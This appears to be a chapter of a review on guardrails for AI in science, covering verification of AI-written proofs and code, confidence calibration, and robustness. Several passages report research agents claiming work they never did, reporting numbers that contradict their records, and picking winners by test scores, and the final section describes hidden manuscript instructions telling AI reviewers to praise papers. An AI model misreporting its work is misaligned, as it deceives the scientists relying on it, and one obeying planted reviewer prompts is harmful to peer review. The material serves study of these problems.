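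OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much AI-written mathematics now needs checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. Those withdrawals are a poor guide to the error rate because they reflect only the errors people had found by then. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". Formalizing a proof in Lean would expose any invalid step, but people would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

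Checking a formal statement is still far less work than checking a long proof. A mathematician can read the theorem and the definitions it uses, then test the definitions on easy cases, such as trying to prove that 4 is odd. Large projects often keep a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of all the formal statements and how they depend on one another. People can use it to compare the formal version with the mathematics they meant.

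Even a faithful statement leaves some scientific questions open. A theorem about an idealised fluid doesn't show that real water behaves the same way, and a valid proof may establish something already known.

### Code that runs correctly and still misleads

Rerunning an analysis is the nearest equivalent in data science. A checker reruns a paper's code on its data and compares the results with those reported. If the numbers match, they came from that code, but the analysis may still not have been a fair test.

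Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that all guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each will score about 50%, give or take 1.6 percentage points, but the best of the 20 will score about 53% on average. With only 100 questions, the best would score about 59%. If the paper reports only the best method, rerunning its code will reproduce the inflated score exactly.

Another such fault is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data, so that the model has in effect seen the answers. People make this mistake too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that documented it in seventeen scientific fields.

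*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for such faults. It used an invented task, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, that could not have appeared in either system's training data.

To test for leakage, the researchers randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score is suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this.

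They then tested how each system chooses which experiment to report. They took five experiments ranked by their results on the training and validation data, which are meant for choosing between methods, and reversed the order of the test scores. A sound procedure would have kept choosing the same experiment. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the last-ranked experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test scores to pick a winner, the same mistake as in the example of the 20 guessing methods.

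Reading the finished paper is a poor way to find these faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit projects, half of which contained a given fault. They first gave the model only the paper, then added the logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False alarm rate | Caught with logs and code | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
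| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research done by AI systems, and the results support this. But the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects, so it can't be relied on to reject papers by itself. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier to spot than natural ones.

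Newer agents still make mistakes of this kind. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories produced by research agents and found mismatches between the claims and the code in 28, including seven cases of leakage. In eight repositories, the code reproduced the reported numbers but didn't do what the paper claimed, so a checker that only reran the code would have missed the problem.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2026 study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed that they had done so. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers removed this selection.

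### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of agent-written papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

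A paper fails the check if it breaks even one integrity condition. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, but it also graded all the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, twice as many papers passed, though the developers' agents ranked in the same order. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, while the ranking appears to depend on it less.

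Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined 256 of the numbers in these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, much like the 20% in the biochar example, which was a real figure from the wrong season. Searching the files for the number catches few of these errors. It accepted between 87% and 95% of them.

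They built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the results file:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom lowers the score of long, generic labels. The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy.

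In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The results file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified the number. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

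Annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified (92%) to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a failure to confirm a number does not show that it is false, as with İlter's "not found" references. A language model doing the same job confirmed more of the sound numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The main weakness of the evidence is that the annotators were two of the paper's authors, although they labelled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts.

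Some checks work without the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention statcheck, which recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a psychology paper and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined. GRIM looks for impossible averages. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the mean can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. Both tools can show that a number is wrong, but a number that passes may still come from the wrong experiment.

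Developers can also build in checks that run while the agent works. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an experiment in which an agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the successes held up. Its reports matched its results only when the software around it blocked it from proceeding without verified results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves its state at each step so that separate audit agents can trace a claim to the code behind it. Scientists used the audit agents to prevent test data from leaking into training and to detect forbidden downloads. The audit agents weren't fully reliable, and in one case they found a set of inflated scores only seven times out of nine.

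### Repeating the experiment

Someone has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the measurements were sound and whether the effect would appear again, because rerunning the code can't show either. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI system can try thousands of proofs and keep the ones that pass, but it can't do the same with field trials of biochar, because each one takes at least a growing season.

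Replication results also need interpreting. Researchers often design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, so on average one in five such replications of a real effect will miss it. A biochar trial might fail because of unusual rain or a different soil. A successful trial would support the claim that biochar raises yields, but not the explanation that it does so by helping soil retain water, unless the researchers designed the trial to test that.

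Laboratories can repeat only a few experiments, so it matters a great deal which ones they run. Igoe and colleagues simulated this choice with their published data by having models pick the experiment most likely to change their estimate. Their trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. They haven't shown the same gain in a working laboratory, where experiments also differ in cost and in how often they fail. Zitnik and colleagues would leave the choice to scientists and have the AI system record which hypothesis is behind each result.

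## Estimating how uncertain an answer is

Claim checkers need something to compare an answer with, such as a source, a proof or a results file. Researchers also ask questions for which nothing suitable is available, so developers have looked for signs in the model's own behaviour that an answer is likely to be wrong. Pantha and colleagues call this guardrail "uncertainty identification" and list it among the guardrails that need little adaptation for science.

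### Confidence, evidence and error bars

Suppose the agronomist's assistant now reports, correctly, that biochar raised maize yields by 9% in the semi-arid trial. If she asks how uncertain that is, she could mean three things. The first is the model's confidence, which is the chance that the assistant has the figure right. The second is the uncertainty in the evidence for the wider claim that biochar helps in dry regions. One three-season trial is weak support for that claim, however accurately the assistant quotes it. The third is the error bar on the 9% itself. Given the variation between plots, the true effect in that trial might be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

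An assistant can be almost certain to quote a figure correctly even when the figure has a wide error bar and other trials disagree with it. A single percentage beside an answer is therefore easy to misread. A reader could take "90% confident" to mean that biochar has a 90% chance of working on her farm.

When an assistant reports a published trial's result, it should copy the error bar from the trial's own statistics. When a neural network makes the prediction itself, someone has to calculate the error bar. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, treat the trained network's weights as uncertain. They vary the weights along the few directions that the training data constrain most, run the network with each variant and use the spread of predictions as the interval. For a network of about a million weights that predicts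 the strength of concrete, three directions were enough for the 90% intervals to contain 90% of the held-out measurements. They used those same measurements to choose the number of directions, so this isn't an independent test. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

Igoe and colleagues tested how frontier models handle uncertainty in the evidence, and found that the models ranked hypotheses fairly well but gave poor probabilities. Most research on uncertainty in language models instead examines the model's own confidence.

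### Ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token).

The product of an answer's token probabilities is a poor guide to whether a long answer is right. If an answer has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the product is only 0.7%. The model also divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". One way to avoid both problems is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and use the probability of the single token "True".

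Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler, and it works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that it matches the actual chance of error.

Confidence expressed in words has the same weakness. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use phrases such as "it is likely" consistently. They measured how often a model's repeated answers contradicted a sentence containing each phrase, then used that rate to predict the rate for new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same type of task and 0.26 when they came from a different type. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 0.08 to 0.12. A scientist who learns how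 reliable a model's "probably" is in chemistry questions shouldn't assume that it is equally reliable in epidemiology.

Agreement among repeated answers needs no report from the model about itself. Like SelfCheckNLI, this method has the model answer a question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, but it simply counts how many of the answers match. Semantic entropy builds on this idea. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by the Oxford research group that developed the method, describes how it groups the answers into clusters with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread over the clusters:

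H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. Suppose a chemist asks ten times for the melting point of a compound, and six answers give 121 °C, three give 131 °C and one gives 142 °C. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, and they give 0 even if all ten are wrong. Entropy also registers how scattered the minority answers are. If the other four answers had all differed from one another, the leading answer would still have had 60% of the total, but the entropy would have been 1.23.

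This version uses only counts. Another weights each answer by its token probability. In both, a language model or a smaller entailment model groups answers that share a meaning, usually by testing whether each one implies the other. OATML found that this grouping can go wrong. In one case, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. In another, it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, which overstated the uncertainty. For a paragraph, the method extracts the claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions afresh. OATML considers about five samples enough and estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

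### Calibration and selective answering

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers with a score of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

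A confidence score can have a low calibration error without being useful. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that if a model is right 65% of the time, a program that reports 65% for every question has a calibration error of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions. A score that is accurate on average across a benchmark can be far too high for one topic within it.

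Laboratories more often need selective answering, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. If it answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate on the answered questions is 5%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with known answers to find the lowest threshold that keeps this error rate within a target.

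Selective answering needs a confidence score that ranks wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing or for the program that always reports 65%.

### A benchmark of scientific questions

The largest test of calibration on scientific questions is *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, February 2026). They tested up to 20 open models from five developers on questions ranging from school science and arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology.

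The first tests used multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made these probabilities much less useful. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not it was correct. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards can't fix this, because nearly identical values no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's models were an exception. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which work through several options before answering, also kept more varied probabilities.

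The main experiment collected 685,000 written-out answers from 12 models, ten for each prompt, and applied four methods to the same answers.

| Method | Source of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes the probability that it is right | A few high numbers, mostly unrelated to accuracy |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | Close to 1 for many models, right or wrong |
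| Claim-conditioned probability | Product of token probabilities, adjusted for alternatives with the same meaning | Close to 0 for long answers |
| Answer consistency | Share of the other samples that reach the same conclusion | Rose with accuracy and was well calibrated |

The result favours comparing conclusions over reading confidence from a single answer, but it doesn't directly support semantic entropy. Müller and colleagues left that method out because of its cost and because, in their trials, splitting a long scientific answer into claims produced tens or hundreds of trivial claims.

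The questions also had short final answers that a program could mark, even when the reasoning ran to thousands of tokens. For the multiple-choice questions, which supplied 87% of the responses, the model judged each option separately as right or wrong, so responses agreed if they gave the same verdict. Deciding whether two literature summaries agree is much harder. The newest models in the test date from August 2025.

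Matta and colleagues found the same order on harder factual questions, but by a smaller margin. For one Qwen reasoning model, agreement among 16 answers had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.60 for the probability of "True". Agreement also had the lowest calibration error of the three, but it was still 0.25 on a version of the measure that gives more weight to large gaps. The agreement scores were also inconsistent with one another. Supplying the answer to the first half of a two-step question should have made the rest easier, yet the score was lower than for the full question in 31% of cases.

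### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Repeating a question is like weighing a sample several times on the same balance. The spread of the readings shows the random error, but not whether every reading is two grams too high. Repeated answers also come from the same model. If its training data contained a wrong melting point, or one that researchers have since corrected, the wrong value may be the most probable answer every time. If that value has a 95% probability on each attempt, all ten answers will give it about 60% of the time.

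Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took each model's most probable answer, randomly sampled 15 more and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same wrong thing. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but roughly as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

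The researchers then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC on the science questions. The probe is a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations. The last column adds a second probe, which uses the activations of another model as it reads the same answer.

| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, self-consistent errors | Probe, self-consistent errors | Probe with second model, self-consistent errors |
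|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The results for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look riskier. The other detectors, including the probes, which don't rely on repetition, also did worse on these errors, and that is more informative.

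Phillips and colleagues found the same problem in March 2026 and called it the "confidently wrong" regime. They tested four small models on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. Many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including both correct answers and hallucinations. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate down to 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question.

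These findings are compatible with the good calibration in the February benchmark. Suppose a model's repeated answers are unanimous on 600 questions and right on 570 of them. Treating unanimous answers as nearly certain is then only slightly overconfident. But the 30 wrong answers have the same score as the 570 right ones, and no threshold is stricter than unanimity, so a laboratory could use this system if it can accept a 5% error rate but not if it needs 1%, however many times it repeats each question.

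Catching the remaining errors requires information from outside the repeated answers. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on questions with known answers and combined it with entropy, which improved selective answering in most of their tests. The clearest exception was combining the probe with semantic entropy on the medical questions, which were the hardest set. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's activations, so a laboratory can't build one for a closed model.

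A second model from another developer is a more practical option. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. That is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and two models trained on the same flawed review article could still both repeat its error. For important facts, checking a reliable source is better than either option.

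### Removing claims until an error bound holds

Selective answering accepts or withholds a whole answer, whereas conformal methods can remove just the doubtful claims and offer a mathematical guarantee. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies these methods to scientific text and describes an earlier version by Mohri and Hashimoto.

The developer first collects n questions with known answers, has the model answer them, splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For each question, the developer notes the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if there were none. Removing every claim with that score or less would have left only true ones. The developer then sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes as the cutoff the value at position

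⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the cutoff.

With 99 questions and a failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th value. The highest score of a false claim in the next answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cutoff, in which case every false claim is removed.

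Suppose the five biochar claims from the earlier example score 0.95 (higher yields), 0.90 (wetter soil), 0.70 (the 20% rise), 0.60 (the cause) and 0.40 (the five-year benefit). A cutoff of 0.75 keeps only the two supported claims. Raising it to 0.97 removes all five, which still satisfies the guarantee because an empty answer contains no false claims. Comparing these methods therefore requires knowing how much of each answer they keep as well as their failure rates.

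Removing claims can also leave gaps. If the system deleted the claim that the soil held more water but kept the claim that the water raised yields, the explanation would lose its basis. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* describes a later method that uses a graph of which claims depend on which, but it needs the true dependencies, which may not be available.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pool. Research questions may violate this assumption because scientists tend to ask what nobody has settled, while the developer can calibrate only on questions with known answers. A model trained on little text about a new material may give high scores to false claims more often than it did on textbook chemistry, and the old cutoff will then be too low. Even when the assumption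 holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, so the system could succeed on 98% of questions about common crops and on far fewer about biochar.

Less obvious changes can break the guarantee too. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), researchers set the cutoff with claims that GPT-4 had written, applied it to claims from an open model, and concluded that the filtering is not robust to such a shift. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing how the model runs after calibration can also violate exchangeability. A laboratory that upgrades its model should therefore repeat the calibration, preferably with recent questions from its own field that its scientists have since answered.

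### Scoring rules that reward guessing

All these methods try to detect doubtful answers after a model has given them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models give such answers, partly by looking at facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. Many scientific facts are probably of this kind, such as a melting point that only one paper reports.

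Further training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't have an answer. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets six right. Model B scores 76 to Model A's 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

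A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs L points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A one-point penalty makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a three-point penalty above 75% and a nine-point penalty above 90%. With a one-point penalty, Model A still scores 70 but Model B drops to 52.

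*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proposes that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it. The researchers tested this on 4,326 factual questions, using a simple safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored lower with the safeguard under ordinary scoring and higher with it under the stated penalty.

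This shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard appears to help. The researchers didn't retrain any models, so the result doesn't show that training under the new rule would reduce hallucination. The preferences that shape a model during training may also matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to human raters and AI graders, who often favour confident, detailed answers over hedged ones.

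*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts these accounts with a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because a model that abstained on everything would never state a falsehood but would be useless. The practical difficulty is abstaining on the right questions. A penalty can't solve that when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the safeguard in the experiment would miss the error because both answers would agree.

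Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A laboratory could write one into its assistant's instructions. The four models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

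## Robustness to changed wording, notation and tampered sources

A model is robust if it gives the same answer when only irrelevant features of the input change. Asking it the same question ten times shows how much its answer varies by chance, but not how much it varies with wording, and two scientists rarely word a question identically. Writing "Tylenol" for "acetaminophen", or 330 centimetres for 3.3 metres, shouldn't alter an answer, but replacing "arid" with "humid" may change which answer is correct. The definition also covers some kinds of tampering. A sentence hidden in a manuscript to win a good review shouldn't affect the review, because it has no bearing on the quality of the research.

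### Accuracy and consistency

Testers write several equivalent versions of each question and compare the model's answers. They measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and consistency, how often the answers to equivalent versions agree. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after rewording, ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 20 answers have changed. Testers need both measures because a model can also be consistently wrong.

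Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in 13 models on general factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model write paraphrases, discarded near-copies and any that failed either of two checks that the meaning was unchanged, and switched off random sampling so that only the wording varied. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the versions. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, but the two grades differed on 14% of questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the test graded separately. Larger models were generally more consistent, and the newest models tested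 date from spring 2025, so current ones may do better.

Paraphrases used to test a model's consistency need checking, because a tester can otherwise mistake correct answers to two different questions for inconsistency. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), researchers read 50 paraphrases of science questions from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B had preserved the meaning in 96% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in only 62%.

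*BioPulse-QA* (2026) reports that typing errors barely affected models' scores on drug labels and clinical trials. Paraphrasing raised some scores and lowered others. On clinical guidelines, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

General robustness tests usually use typing errors and paraphrases. Scientific wording can also change in other ways without changing the meaning, such as when one drug has two names. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* similarly objects that most tests of deliberate attacks were designed for general use, although SciTrust 2.0 does include robustness tests for science.

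### Drug names, molecules and units

In the best-known early test, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in two sets of medical exam questions, and performance fell by 1% to 10% (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*). They also found test questions in widely used training data, so the models may have partly memorised the original wording. In *MathAdv* (2026), theorem-proving models similarly solved an original problem but failed an equivalent version more often than the reverse, though the numbers were small.

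Models can give false information about a drug even when they know its brand and generic names. According to *When helpfulness backfires*, GPT-4 and two related models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, but all three still complied with 50 out of 50 requests for false information that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. Both kinds of name belong in tests because both people and models use them. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that, in answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline, chatbots used the brand name Zoloft 16.5% of the time with clinicians and 35.3% with patients.

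The effect is much larger for molecules. Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, which encodes its atoms and bonds as text. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models on 896 approved drugs, giving either the common name or the SMILES string. The models had to say what each drug treats and whether it contains a benzene ring, a hexagon of carbon atoms visible in the structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

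| Model | Use, from name | Use, from SMILES | Benzene ring, from name | Benzene ring, from SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B (chemistry model) | 38.8 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 | 1.2 | 58.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 | 0.9 | 71.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 1.2 | 65.5 | 90.4 |

The models often knew facts about a molecule that they couldn't retrieve from its SMILES string. ChemDFM correctly named 62 molecules from their strings, but it gave the right use for these molecules only 3.2% of the time when given the string, compared with 40.3% when given the name. Adding the name to the string restored 92% to 99% of the lost accuracy across the six models reported.

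Supplying both a molecule's string and its name can also cause errors if the two don't match. When Saadi and Wang paired one molecule's string with another's name, the models took the drug's use from the name and the benzene ring from the string. When asked directly whether a string and a name matched, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules. Ordinary chemistry software should therefore confirm that the string and name match before they go into the prompt.

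Newer models have trouble with notation too. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models with nine notations and found that no notation was best for every task. In one test, GPT-5.4-Mini counted hydrogen-bonding sites correctly 98% of the time when the input listed every atom and bond, and 81% of the time when the input was in SMILES. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models converted common names into SMILES correctly only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time.

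One remedy is to look up each name and convert it to a standard form before the question reaches the model. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling* reports that a language model correctly recognised 95% of 2,141 drug trade names. It failed on the other 104, so the system needs to show the user which drug it has looked up.

Unit errors vary more from model to model. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) restated quantities in smaller units, such as centimetres for metres. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, while the other four systems lost at most 2.6 points. Most of Mistral's remaining errors were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Some scientific conversions require more than moving a decimal point. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025)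 give the example of HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, which American laboratories report as a percentage and British ones in millimoles per mole. They warn that a careless conversion could reverse a treatment decision.

Rare terms cause the opposite failure, in which the answer stays the same when it should change. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". Models often described these as real drugs (dimicillin as an antibiotic), and did so less often when the ending was invented too. The same shortcut affects real drugs. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that the institute's Olmo 3 model showed little sign of specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and seemed to rely on the name's ending for another 12% to 18%. An answer based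 on the ending may be right about the class of drug but wrong about the drug itself. Rewording the question won't reveal this, because the ending stays the same.

### One question in two notations

A laboratory can use a robustness test as a guardrail by asking a model the same question in two notations and comparing the answers. In one of Atta-Duncan's problems, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated that 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 metres.

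The guardrail would ask again with boards 3.3 metres long. Suppose the model now answers 36.3 metres. Both answers are in metres, so the program can divide one by the other:

3,630 / 36.3 = 100.

The answers differ by a factor of exactly 100, which suggests that the model failed to convert centimetres. A check for only a number followed by a unit would have passed the wrong answer.

The comparison works only if the program converts both answers to the same form. Atta-Duncan's scoring program originally couldn't read numbers written like 1.494 × 10⁴, and it gave GPT-OSS-20B 1.7% on problems in scientific notation. Correcting the program raised the score to 98.8%. One molecule can also have several valid chemical names, so *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) uses software to convert each name to a structure and compares the structures.

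As a guardrail, the method raised many false alarms. Atta-Duncan gave five systems 120 problems in three notations each, under two settings. The answers disagreed in 122 of the 1,200 cases, but the answer chosen by vote was correct in 121 of those. Rewording the problems without changing the numbers produced only 15 disagreements. The problems were so easy that there were almost no errors to catch, so harder ones might produce fewer false alarms per error caught. For now, the evidence better supports using such questions to choose a model. A laboratory that had tried them on Mistral Small 4 would have seen the 28-point drop before relying on the model.

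### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some manuscripts on arXiv contained instructions for AI reviewers to judge the paper favourably. Readers couldn't see the instructions on the page, but language models could read them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv and none on four other preprint servers. The true number is probably higher, since authors could have removed the text before posting their papers.

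Some authors defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because setting a real trap wouldn't require asking for praise. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took the same view in a 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), and compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe.

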